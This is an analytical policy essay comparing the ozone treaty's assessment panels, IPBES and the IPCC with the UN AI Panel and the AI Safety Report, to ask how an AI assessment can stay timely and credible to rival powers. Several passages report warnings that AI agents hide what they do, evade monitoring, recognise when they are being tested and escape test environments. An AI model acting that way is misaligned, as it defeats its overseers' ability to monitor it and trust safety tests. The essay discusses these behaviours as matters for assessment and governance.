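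The last row assumes that the trend will last four years, and nobody knows whether it will. But even at the slower rate, the systems available when a two-year fast-track assessment is published would handle tasks ten times as long as the systems described by evidence collected at its start. Ozone assessments have no comparable problem, because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for decades and a four-year-old account of its chemistry is still mostly right.

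Findings about AI go out of date at different rates. Statements that models cannot do something are the most fragile, since one new model can refute them. Other findings last longer, such as the fact that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and an assessment does not need to establish these again every quarter. A body that revised everything at the same pace would waste its experts' time on stable findings and still be late in updating those that change quickly.

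Reporting more often also gives governments more to read. At the IPBES session in Manchester, Latin American and Caribbean countries said that getting governments to use the assessments was one of the platform's "greatest challenges", and asked for shorter summaries in simpler language. A small ministry that struggles with one IPBES summary a year will not read a new AI brief every month. A short list of the findings that have changed since the last report, with the old and new wording side by side, would probably help it more.

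### Waiting for clear evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the same dilemma in its report and its July announcement. The panel cites Bengio and colleagues for it, so its agreement adds little independent support.

The dilemma is worse when governments cannot undo a decision. Suppose early tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, but a proper trial would take nine months. If the developer offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw access once the trial confirms the danger. People may be harmed in the meantime, but withdrawing access is still worthwhile. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them, so governments would have had to act nine months earlier, on the early tests alone.

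Faster assessment shortens only part of the delay. For CFC-11, most of the delay came before scientists published their evidence in 2018, and the parties asked their panels to investigate that year. A quicker panel could have saved some months, but more measuring stations might have saved years. Similarly, an AI panel that publishes monthly will still miss failures that no one has tested for or that a company has not disclosed.

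Waiting may even make the evidence worse, although the dilemma seems to assume that the evidence becomes clearer with time, as it did for ozone. The UN panel warns that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A reassuring test result from a future model could therefore be weaker evidence than the same result from a current model.

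A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning would justify restricting almost any new technology. If weak evidence of danger and a lack of evidence both justify action, no finding could count against a restriction. The UN panel avoids this mistake in its September brief, which does not predict a severe loss of control. An assessment can also state what result would weaken the case for concern. For example, experts who worry that agents evade monitoring could specify a test that would make them less worried if several models passed it.

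Experts could also report how long the missing evidence will take to arrive, and how long a measure would take to work once governments adopt it. Suppose a decisive study will take six months and a licensing rule would take 18 months to come into force. A government that waits for the study before starting work on the rule will have no protection for two years. If it drafts the rule while the study runs, it can save up to six months and can drop the rule if the study finds no danger.

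## Keeping rival powers inside, or credible without them

Even a fast and careful assessment will have little effect on a government that thinks quoting it would help a rival. An assessment is credible to rival powers if each can use its findings without appearing to concede anything to the other. For example, an American official should be able to cite a finding that AI agents often evade monitoring in support of a testing rule, without seeming to accept that the UN should govern AI. A Chinese official should be able to cite the same finding without seeming to endorse American limits on chip exports.

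Keeping rival powers inside an assessment is easier if a finding leaves the remedy open and each government's own scientists can check it. It is harder if one side's ministry publishes the report, or if a rival's diplomats have already used the finding as an accusation. The parties to the ozone treaty avoided an accusation over CFC-11 by leaving China's name out of their decisions.

Membership doesn't show whether a state uses an assessment, since a state can belong to a body and ignore its reports, or leave and still rely on them. What its officials argue about is a better sign. In July 2026 the ozone parties discussed TEAP's estimate of how much money developing countries would need. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the United States complained that TEAP was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist", while China wanted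 the funding to match the needs TEAP had identified. Both argued from the same document, and TEAP welcomed an American suggestion for filling a gap in its data.

### How the ozone treaty brought in reluctant states

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, but several large states at first had good reasons to stay out. The Soviet Union was still building CFC factories under its five-year plan. Article 2 of the protocol therefore lets a country add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 baseline if its national legislation provided for the factories before 1987, it finishes them by the end of 1990, and its consumption stays within half a kilogram per person. Negotiators wrote the clause in general terms but with the Soviet Union in mind. The Soviet Union could join without abandoning its plan, and the other parties had to tolerate some extra CFCs.

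China and India expected to need many more refrigerators, and richer countries had caused most of the damage. The protocol gave developing countries a grace period in which they could increase their use of the chemicals, but both governments also wanted financial help. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

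The timing suggests that the money mattered, though countries also had a reason to join because the protocol restricts trade with non-parties. The parties still use trade restrictions as a penalty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade with them in HCFCs, a group of ozone-depleting refrigerants. They had never done this to a party before.

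The assessment panels provided none of these incentives. The treaty had already brought their audience together, which an AI assessment cannot expect. Seats for experts from developing countries, which the parties want to supply about half of TEAP's members, probably helped too. An Indian official who doubted that a substitute would work in India, for example, could ask an Indian expert who had helped to assess it. But the seats and the money arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the seats achieved alone.

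The fund also gives the parties a regular reason to consult TEAP. TEAP's revised funding estimate for 2027–2029 was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat announced that the parties settled in November on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. That total is 41% to 57% of TEAP's estimate. Donors had argued that the previous round, of almost $1 billion, far exceeded what developing countries could use.

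Governments can therefore use the same assessor without agreeing to pay the amount it estimates. This makes it easier for rival governments to stay, but if donors regularly pay about half the estimate, developing countries may start to question whether the estimates serve a purpose.

### The American exit from IPBES

On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including IPBES and the IPCC (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) states that the 66 bodies operate contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. The State Department's criteria also included redundancy and mismanagement, according to the American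 Society of International Law. These reasons cover all 66 bodies, including a cotton committee and a forum of European road laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what the government held against IPBES in particular.

Line-by-line approval may make it harder for a government to disown a text it has agreed to, but a veto over wording is of little use to a government that objects to the institution or its subject. The United States left both IPBES, which it had helped to found, and the IPCC, although it could have blocked any sentence in their summaries.

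The exit also left IPBES short of money. When members met in Manchester a month later, the platform's chair, David Obura, acknowledged the gap and asked for another $2.5 million a year. IISD describes this sum as the difference between the budget and current spending, so it may not match what the United States used to pay. France offered an additional €300,000, Japan $200,000 and the UK £500,000, which together come to a little over $1 million. The UK's pledge, for 2026, was smaller than the £1.3 million it gave in 2025.

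Cyprus, Iceland, Malta, Poland, Rwanda and Slovenia also joined IPBES at the session, and all 27 EU states are now members. The additions make the platform more representative but may not do much for its budget, since few members contribute to its trust fund, which the Plenary noted "with concern".

American scientists can continue to write assessments after their government leaves. The US government nominated no authors for the IPCC's current round of reports, but American scientists were nominated through other channels, and 55 of the authors work at US institutions, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean for climate* (2026). Governments normally pay for their authors' travel, so philanthropies have provided funding instead, and a new alliance of American universities is raising money. But if the US government stays away, no American delegate will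 help to decide the wording of the summaries.

Fewer experts could take the same route at IPBES, where nominees of organisations may fill at most a fifth of the places. If the US government stops nominating experts, an American biologist would probably have to compete for one of those places with candidates from universities and campaign groups around the world.

In a statement carried in EnviroNews Nigeria's *U.S. withdrawal* (2026), Obura describes American decision-makers as among the most prolific users of IPBES's work. As chair he has an interest in emphasising this, but a state wildlife agency or a bank can still read the next report after the withdrawal. The IPCC replied to the American announcement that participation is voluntary and open to every UN member, with or without a formal announcement. A future US government could therefore return simply by sending a delegation, which seems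 a good rule for any body that expects disputes among its members.

### Why the ozone treaties were not on the list

The list of 66 bodies omits the Montreal Protocol, its parent treaty (the Vienna Convention), the Multilateral Fund and UNEP. That could change, because according to the memorandum, Trump's review continues.

Commercial interests explain more of the ozone treaties' survival than better assessments do. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, reported six months earlier that an American exit was unlikely, partly because it could hurt American businesses. These businesses sell equipment that uses the newer refrigerants, and the fund helps create markets for it in developing countries. In 2020, during Trump's first term, Congress passed a law to reduce HFCs with the support of the US Chamber of Commerce. IPBES has no comparable industry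 behind it, and the United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty most closely connected with IPBES's work.

Business support is the explanation that best fits the facts, but this is an inference, because the memorandum gives no reasons for what it leaves out. Legal status cannot be the whole explanation, because the list includes the UN climate treaty, which the Senate approved by 92 votes to none in 1992. Hostility to climate policy doesn't explain the difference either, because the United States has ratified the Montreal Protocol's Kigali Amendment, which exists to limit warming.

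Even so, in 2025 the administration tried to take back money for the ozone treaty as part of a $437 million cut to international programmes. The United States had provided about a quarter of the treaty's Multilateral Fund since 1991. Schonhardt also reported that proposed cuts at NASA and NOAA, the US oceans and atmosphere agency, could weaken the monitoring that shows whether countries keep to the treaty. The panels depend on this monitoring too, so a government can remain a party while cutting off some of their evidence.

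An AI assessment might gain similar protection if companies found it useful, for example because regulators in several markets accepted the test methods it judged reliable. But companies that depended on the assessment would have more reason to try to influence it.

### The vote on the UN AI Panel

The General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members (AP, 2026) did not vote. China and Russia voted in favour, along with America's European allies, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

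The United States had insisted on a recorded vote. In August 2025 it had let the Assembly create the panel without one, even though it was willing to vote alone that day. It cast the only vote against another resolution, on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025).

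In February the American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so that part of the complaint does not apply to it. The rest concerns whether the UN should deal with AI at all, which better science from the panel could not settle. She objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which may leave room for a different arrangement or may just be diplomatic phrasing.

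China's representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The panel can do both, and China could later check whether it had. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) includes no explanation from Russia. Ukraine supported having a panel but abstained over a single appointment, because the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank.

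The recorded vote made the panel harder for Americans to use, because a Washington official who quotes the panel may now appear to concede an argument that the United States lost by 115 votes.

Inside the panel, nationality seems to have caused less trouble. Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve alongside Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Ressa told governments that the hardest part "was not the differences between nations", according to UN Transcripts. As a co-chair, Ressa has reason to stress harmony, and the panel does not have to deal with military AI, where its members would probably find it harder to agree. But because the members are individuals, the United States cannot withdraw from the panel and can only withhold money, evidence and attention.

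An early Chinese response shows how a rival can use the panel's report. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) calls the report a common starting point. The commentary highlights the American share of computing power and the importance of Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and suggests chip export controls as a subject for early study. An American could cite the same figure for computing power as proof of success. Both could use the report without conceding anything, because the panel describes the concentration of computing power without judging who should have the chips.

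### The AI Safety Report without Washington

The United States backed the first edition of the AI Safety Report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed in February 2026. The United States was still on the list of advisers in July 2025. China kept its nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel.

Having a nominee commits China to very little, since under the UK government's procedures the nominee can comment and record a dissent but has no vote. That may be part of the attraction, because China can see the work early and dispute it, and still ignore the findings later.

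The report has a British sponsor, a Canadian chair and a secretariat partly inside the UK's AI Security Institute. The United States is a close ally of both countries, yet it did not take part in the second edition, while China did. Reassuring the government that seems more likely to stay out, in this case China, is therefore not enough, because any government can stay out after a change of policy.

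The two governments have also begun to deal with each other directly. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

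Shared science could be modestly useful in these talks. A channel for reporting incidents will work badly if one side reports every escape from a test environment and the other reports only those that cause damage. Diplomats could take a definition from either AI assessment without citing it, and the United States would not have to change its position on the UN.

### A neutral host

The choice of host affects who can attend meetings and who employs the staff. A government that expects its delegates to have trouble entering the host country has a reason to distrust a meeting before it begins. Russia persuaded IPBES members in Manchester to add a passage calling for every member's representatives to have unimpeded entry to future host countries, and for visas without discrimination.

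A neutral host also makes it harder to allege that one government controls the assessment. The British institute that houses part of the AI Safety Report's secretariat tests AI models for its own government. A Chinese critic could suggest that the institute shapes the report to suit British policy, even if its staff only arrange meetings and collect comments. Moving the staff to a university in Singapore or Switzerland, for example, would remove this argument, although they would then depend on another government for their visas and perhaps their salaries.

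Neutrality has achieved little against boycotts. The UN's membership makes it about as neutral as an organisation can be, but the United States objected to the UN's involvement itself. Similarly, American officials missed the IPCC's session in Hangzhou, China, in March 2025 and the next one in Lima, so the Chinese venue was evidently not the main obstacle.

### Spread funding

Of the safeguards against a boycott, money has the effect that is easiest to calculate. If a donor that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves, the others must increase their payments by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace the lost money.

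| Share paid by the donor that leaves | Increase needed from everyone else |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 30% | 43% |

The United States has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, about $67 million, according to Carbon Brief. When it cut its funding in 2017, other countries paid more until it resumed. But by October 2025 the IPCC was warning of an "accelerating decline" in contributions, and its figures include no American payment that year.

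Limiting each donor to 10% of the budget would make any single departure manageable. But the body would need at least ten donors, and IPBES has trouble finding enough donors even with 153 members. A strict limit could also force the body to refuse money it needs. It might be better to let large donors give more than 10% only if the excess goes into a reserve, which the body could spend if a donor left.

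Having several donors helps against a charge of capture only if they differ from one another. A Fudan University commentary lists the UN AI Panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. It cites this as a reason for rich countries to share more resources, but a hostile reader could point out that all three governments are American allies. A modest contribution from Brazil or Indonesia would answer that criticism better than a large one from France. Donors should also pay before the panel chooses its subjects, so that no donor appears to have bought a thematic brief.

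The amounts governments contribute matter to the panel's work as well as to appearances. Bengio told governments that the panel's meeting in Madrid had been crucial and asked them to keep funding such meetings.

### Co-chairs from rival states

If an American and a Chinese scientist led an assessment together, claims that either country had captured it would be much less plausible. Both scientists would have to defend the same report at home. Critics in either country could still call their own scientist unrepresentative, but they would have to explain why a respected compatriot had endorsed the report.

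A boycott could hurt an assessment co-chaired by people from rival powers more than one led by outsiders. Kate Calvin, who co-chairs the IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, was NASA's chief scientist. Carbon Brief reports that NASA abolished that post and ended the contract for the group's technical support unit. The group lost this support because one government had been supplying it. Co-chairs of an AI assessment should have staff paid by neither rival, and preferably should not be civil servants themselves.

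The co-chairs' governments could also put pressure on them. A Chinese co-chair at a state institute might find it dangerous to sign a finding that embarrassed Beijing, and an American co-chair might fear losing a laboratory's federal grants. If publication required both signatures, each government could block it by pressuring its own co-chair. Instead, the co-chairs could run the meetings and the whole panel could decide on the findings, with either co-chair free to publish a dissent.

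The UN AI Panel's current co-chairs come from Canada and the Philippines, which avoids these problems but gives neither rival much sense of ownership. As a cautious experiment, the panel could have an American and a Chinese expert jointly lead one working group. If a government forced one of them out, the panel might lose a chapter but could still publish the rest.

### Parallel national reviews

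Authors could also send the same near-final draft to a scientific institution in each rival country. Both institutions would answer the same questions about whether the text describes the evidence accurately, whether its conclusions follow from that evidence, and what it has missed. They would publish their reviews with the authors' replies, but neither could block the report.

Separate American and Chinese reviews of the same findings come closest to making an assessment credible to both rivals. Officials in each country could cite their own country's review without having to praise the UN or the other country. If the reviews disagreed, readers could see which finding was in dispute and what evidence each side offered.

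The arrangement could survive a boycott, because a university or academy can review a draft without its government's support. American universities have organised to support IPCC authors, which suggests that some would volunteer to review drafts. Their review would probably carry less weight in Washington than an official one, but an administration that later changed its mind could use it.

The reviewers' independence would be the weak point. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a state institution, and American reviewers may depend on federal grants or on computing power from AI companies. Either government could present its policy as peer review. Requiring evidence for every objection would make this easier to spot but would not prevent it. It would also help if reviewers knew the panel's rules. At the February vote, according to the United Nations, the UK urged members to publish how they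 would use evidence and handle disagreements.

The closest precedent is IPBES's practice of publishing review comments with its authors' responses. But IPBES doesn't ask rival institutions for a verdict on each main finding, so the effect of such verdicts on a suspicious government is largely untested. The two reviews could run at the same time and might take six weeks for a yearly report. For an urgent brief, the panel could publish first and add the reviews when they arrived.

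## How much of the ozone success was due to its assessments

An AI panel could copy many features of the ozone panels, but this makes sense only if those features helped to protect the ozone layer. The argument for copying them has four premises:

1. The Montreal Protocol worked.
2. The assessments helped to make it work.
3. The panels' design explains why governments and companies acted on the assessments.
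4. AI is similar enough to ozone depletion for the same design to work again.

All four have to be true. For example, if the treaty succeeded mainly because CFCs were easy to replace, an AI panel with the same rules might write equally good reports that governments ignore.

### Did the treaty work?

The treaty worked. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson credited the ozone regime with cutting ozone-depleting chemicals by 95% in 15 years. Illegal production of CFC-11 in China was a serious lapse, but global emissions of the chemical have since fallen close to the level before it.

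Companies often cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals before the treaty required it, so they might have done so without a treaty. Parson himself writes that the private cuts "almost made the regulations appear superfluous". But companies that expected stricter limits had good reason to move early, and they might not have done so if no limits had been coming.

### What the science assessments changed

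Parson gave his full account in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). According to the book's AbeBooks description, he argues that scientific claims, however well verified, did not change what governments and companies did until authoritative assessments endorsed them.

Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone. American, British, European and UN bodies then assessed the evidence separately for about a decade. The National Academies' *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments* says these assessments came from conventional small panels, none with enough international standing to support a treaty. The American and British panels used scientists from their own countries, so other governments could easily dismiss their findings as national positions.

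The 1985 assessment involved hundreds of scientists from many countries. Its sponsors included two UN agencies and government bodies from Britain, West Germany and the United States. It also addressed the specific question of how much ozone the world would lose if CFC emissions kept growing. After the experts predicted substantial losses, governments could still doubt that the damage had begun, but they had less excuse for letting emissions grow.

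The National Academies considers this assessment essential to breaking ten years of deadlock. It cites Parson and the lead American negotiator, Richard Benedick, so its judgement is not fully independent of theirs.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, disputes the idea that unified science drove the politics. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, a year before the report he considers perhaps the most important came out. That report established that ozone was declining worldwide, but he writes that even then it offered no consensus on the cause.

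Grundmann gives commercial reasons for the change in American policy. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and American producers complained that this gave their European competitors an unfair advantage. From 1986 the American companies reconsidered their opposition to controls, while European producers still resisted them, citing scientific uncertainty. Both groups could read the same 1985 assessment, so the science alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

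The 1988 report came late, but the 1985 assessment probably helped. Its effect is hard to isolate because scientists also reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which caused alarm. The 1985 assessment was finished before the treaty's panels existed, so the panels' design cannot explain why governments signed the treaty.

### How the technology panel made faster cuts possible

The evidence that assessments mattered is better for the years after 1987. In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to challenge these figures, because the companies that used CFCs held most of it.

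The organisers of the treaty's first technology panel therefore recruited mainly from those companies. They set up a separate group for each kind of use, such as refrigerants, solvents and foams, to examine which substitutes would work in particular products. They excluded experts from CFC producers until 1990, because negotiators distrusted these firms after years of obstruction.

Companies sent good people to the groups because they needed help. Governments had just agreed to halve CFC use, and many people expected tighter limits. The groups let competitors work on the problem together with protection from antitrust law and learn where new markets might open. According to the National Academies, the organisers relied on experts with similar knowledge and conflicting commercial interests to challenge each other's claims, instead of using peer review.

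Parson reports that the panel often found that companies could make deeper and faster cuts than people had believed. These judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Panel members then taught other companies what they had learned about substitutes, so the assessment itself helped make the cuts possible. A report on the atmosphere cannot change its subject in this way.

The panel was only partly responsible for the difference between the 1979 estimates and what companies later achieved, because technology improved in the meantime and the treaty created a market for substitutes. Parson was recommending the panel as a model for climate policy, so he had reason to stress its strengths. But his explanation of how the panel worked is specific and fits the speed of the cuts.

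### Each report had a decision waiting

The treaty let governments act on these findings quickly. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can use the panels' assessments to tighten limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists. The procedure is called an adjustment:

1. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority, which must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting.
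3. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notification.

No national parliament has to ratify an adjustment. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires a treaty amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

A chronology by NOAA shows how closely decisions followed the early assessments. The same pattern continued in 1995.

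| Assessments | Decision | Main change for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 | Phase out CFCs by 2000 instead of halving their use |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase out CFCs by 1996 |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | Phase out methyl bromide by 2010, a date the parties later brought forward to 2005 |

The experts also presented their findings as choices. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) compared the existing treaty with options such as a complete CFC phase-out. It is dated 25 July, and the governments' working group on treaty changes met on 28 August. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) included an accelerated phase-out among its options for a meeting the following April.

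The science panel compared options using a single measure that combined the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by the damage they do to ozone. Negotiators could see on a graph how soon each option would bring the total below a dangerous level, without needing to understand the chemistry.

The dates alone do not prove that the reports changed the decisions, since governments might have tightened the limits anyway. But officials had a reason to read each report, because they would soon have to vote or negotiate on its subject.

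### Rival explanations

Agreement was also easier because CFC production was concentrated. Grundmann cites a finding that five companies in four countries dominated world production, so governments had few producers to control, and most other countries had no large CFC industry to defend.

Many uses of CFCs were also easy to give up. According to the 1999 synthesis of the panels' work, edited by Albritton and Kuijpers, over half of CFC production had once gone into "lower-value" products such as aerosol toiletries, noisemakers and toys. Alternatives for these existed, but companies had seen little reason to use them. Refrigeration and many other uses still lacked substitutes in the mid-1980s, and testing new ones for safety looked expensive.

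The treaty's trade restrictions and the payments from its Multilateral Fund also gave many governments good reasons to join and comply, even if their officials never read an assessment.

Some of these explanations overlap with Parson's. Substitutes were affordable partly because companies developed and shared them through the technology panel. In 1987 nobody could be sure what they would cost. The panel helped governments and companies find out, which made the next round of cuts less frightening.

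The small number of producers, the trade restrictions and the payments are probably the main reasons so many countries joined and stayed. The assessments better explain why the parties tightened the controls so quickly. Nobody can put a percentage on either contribution, because there is no similar treaty without panels to compare with the ozone treaty.

### Which parts of the design mattered

Independence and regular reporting were not enough to ensure that an ozone panel influenced policy. The three panels served the same treaty, and all had unusual freedom from political control and reported on a regular schedule. Yet the National Academies found "no evidence" that the substance of the environmental effects panel's reports had ever mattered in policy debates.

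The difference may have arisen because negotiators choosing a phase-out date needed to know how the ozone layer would respond and how fast industry could change. They had less need for a new estimate of crop damage or skin cancer, since they had already agreed that ozone loss was dangerous.

Parson compares TEAP with the IPCC's working group on reducing greenhouse gas emissions. He blames that group's vague findings partly on its lack of industry experts and partly on its slow procedures, including line-by-line approval. But he argues that companies join such work mainly when they face or expect regulation, and in 2002 few countries had serious limits on greenhouse gases. Changing the working group's procedures might therefore have achieved little.

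TEAP's record supports the view that incentives mattered. Its design worked best when a binding limit gave rival companies a shared problem. According to Parson, when companies thought they could block further controls, the panel failed to attract serious participants and its reports were weaker. When particular companies stood to gain or lose a great deal, their experts were reluctant to share information. By 2007, the National Academies noted, industry's interests had moved away from the questions governments still needed answered, and recruiting enough experts had become harder. TEAP's earlier success had also provoked a backlash from people who wanted more political control.

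### IPBES has no limits to tighten

No treaty obliges governments to act on an IPBES assessment. Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, examined how well the platform works without such a duty. They analysed 195 survey responses and heard from more than 110 people in interviews and group discussions.

They were impressed by what IPBES had produced on a fraction of the budget of bodies such as the IPCC. In the survey, 89% of those who answered agreed that the platform was scientifically independent and credible. The survey went to IPBES's own audiences, so the wider public might be less likely to agree. Participants also warned that negotiations over summaries were becoming more adversarial, with challenges to some of the authors' scientific findings.

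The review was less positive about how governments use the assessments. Many countries lack the staff to apply global findings to their own circumstances, and some users found the summaries too long and academic. Assessments also don't always fit conventions' timetables for making decisions.

IPBES keeps a database where governments and others can report uses of its work. By October 2025, it contained 617 entries. Stott and colleagues mention that officials in Japan cite the assessments when the cabinet approves the national biodiversity strategy, and that the EU has updated its list of invasive species because of them. However, reporting is voluntary, and an entry does not show that a policy would have been different without IPBES. The platform's indicators for its supporting work are even less informative, since nearly 80% count activities or outputs such as workshops and publications.

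The best example of influence is the Global Biodiversity Framework, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in December 2022. According to the review, it drew on the 2019 global assessment's account of the direct causes of biodiversity loss, such as pollution and overharvesting, and the indirect causes behind them, such as consumption and economic incentives. The framework has separate targets for several direct causes, including pollution, invasive species and the harvesting of wild species.

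IPBES helped governments choose biodiversity targets, but it cannot make them meet those targets. Each country largely decides its own contribution, and governments have no procedure like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments for imposing a tighter limit on everyone.

Still, the assessment came out while governments were preparing a new framework, so it could inform their decision. The next one may have the same advantage. IISD's *IPBES Assessments Seek to Inform Action to Combat Biodiversity Loss* reports that the second global assessment, expected in 2028, should inform talks on what follows the framework after 2030. But Stott and colleagues project that IPBES will use up its financial reserves at around the same time.

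Governments welcomed the review in Manchester in February 2026 but discussed its substance only briefly, according to IISD. They asked for a costed plan to carry out its recommendations, which they will consider in the second half of 2027.

The comparison with ozone is somewhat unfair to IPBES. Farming, fishing, building and trade contribute to biodiversity loss, and no small group of companies could end it by changing a few products. Even a binding treaty would probably have achieved less than the Montreal Protocol.

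### What AI has in common with ozone

AI meets some of the conditions that helped the ozone panels, but it lacks most of those that made governments and companies act.

| Condition in the ozone case | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| A few companies dominated production | Partly. Few companies train the most capable models, but many people can run and modify open-weight ones. |
| Rival companies had overlapping expertise | Yes. Competing developers understand each other's methods well enough to challenge weak claims. |
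| Companies needed help to meet a binding international limit | No. Some jurisdictions have AI laws, but no global treaty limits what developers may build. |
| Substitutes could do the same job safely | Mostly no. The abilities that make a model useful can also make it dangerous, though better safeguards can reduce the risk. |
| Outsiders could measure the problem | Partly. They can test open-weight models freely, but closed models only within limits. |
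| One measure summarised progress | No. No single score covers misuse, accidents and loss of control. |
| The treaty penalised outsiders and paid poorer members | No. Countries restrict some AI exports, but not to enforce a common agreement. |
| Governments could adjust existing rules after each report | No. The UN AI Panel reports to a dialogue that has no rules to adjust. |

Even if governments wanted an AI treaty, they would lack common measures to base it on. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or a definition of a car. Ozone negotiators could set a limit in tonnes of a named chemical, which a factory manager would understand. To limit "dangerous capability" in AI, governments would first have to agree on how to test for it.

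AI companies would also have less reason to cooperate. A refrigerator maker in 1988 had to find a substitute for CFCs or risk losing its business, whereas an AI developer that faces no binding limit can withhold what it knows about safeguards and may gain an advantage by doing so.

### What the Geneva meeting did with the UN panel's report

The UN AI Panel's preliminary report had its first official use at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres had told journalists that the meeting would begin to "turn science into shared action", according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Governments had received the report only five days before the meeting, so most ministries had little time to prepare a response.

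CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside one hour for the panel's presentation. Governments and other participants then gave speeches and held discussions on separate themes.

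Wang Lu and Chen Junxia (2026), in Xinhua's Chinese-language service, called the report an important reference for the discussions. They gave particular attention to Haitao Song, the panel member who presented its work on governance and reliability. Song said that unequal access to infrastructure and advanced models had left developing countries less able to evaluate and audit AI systems. He also praised China's efforts to build that capacity through the UN. Song sits on the panel as an individual, but a sceptical American official could see his remarks as a Chinese government message delivered with the panel's authority.

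Participants called for an inclusive and beneficial system of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The meeting's co-chairs later identified four "areas of emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Two of these were that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can benefit.

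These points agree with the panel's findings on unequal computing power, but many governments had been making the same points for years, so it is hard to tell whether the report changed anyone's position. These conclusions do not require any government or company to do anything differently.

It would be unfair to call the meeting a failure for that reason, because governments created it for discussion. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the meeting's purpose as giving governments and others an inclusive space to deliberate. One two-day session and a preliminary report are also too little evidence to judge what the panel can achieve.

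The UN AI Panel's position is closer to that of the ozone scientists in 1985 than to TEAP's in 1990. Like the AI panel, the 1985 assessment had no binding limits to inform, but it probably helped governments agree on some by giving a widely trusted answer to a question that had held up the negotiations. The AI panel could have a similar effect if governments began serious negotiations on AI and a disputed scientific question held them up.

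## Complete designs for AI, tested on one disputed finding

A rule that works well in one assessment body can fail in another, because the rules depend on each other. TEAP can keep governments out of its text partly because governments have already chosen its questions and its members. The AI Safety Report can come out quickly because no government has to agree with it. Anyone designing an AI assessment therefore has to compare complete sets of rules.

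### Four designs and a radiation committee

In the first design, governments approve the summary, as they do at IPBES and the IPCC. The main weakness is that one government can delay the text or remove details from it. Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to assess AI this way, but they admit that the IPCC has struggled with growing politicization and that later bodies with similar designs have not matched its influence. IPBES gained flexibility by forming working groups as needed and using a wider range of sources, but they think this made it somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

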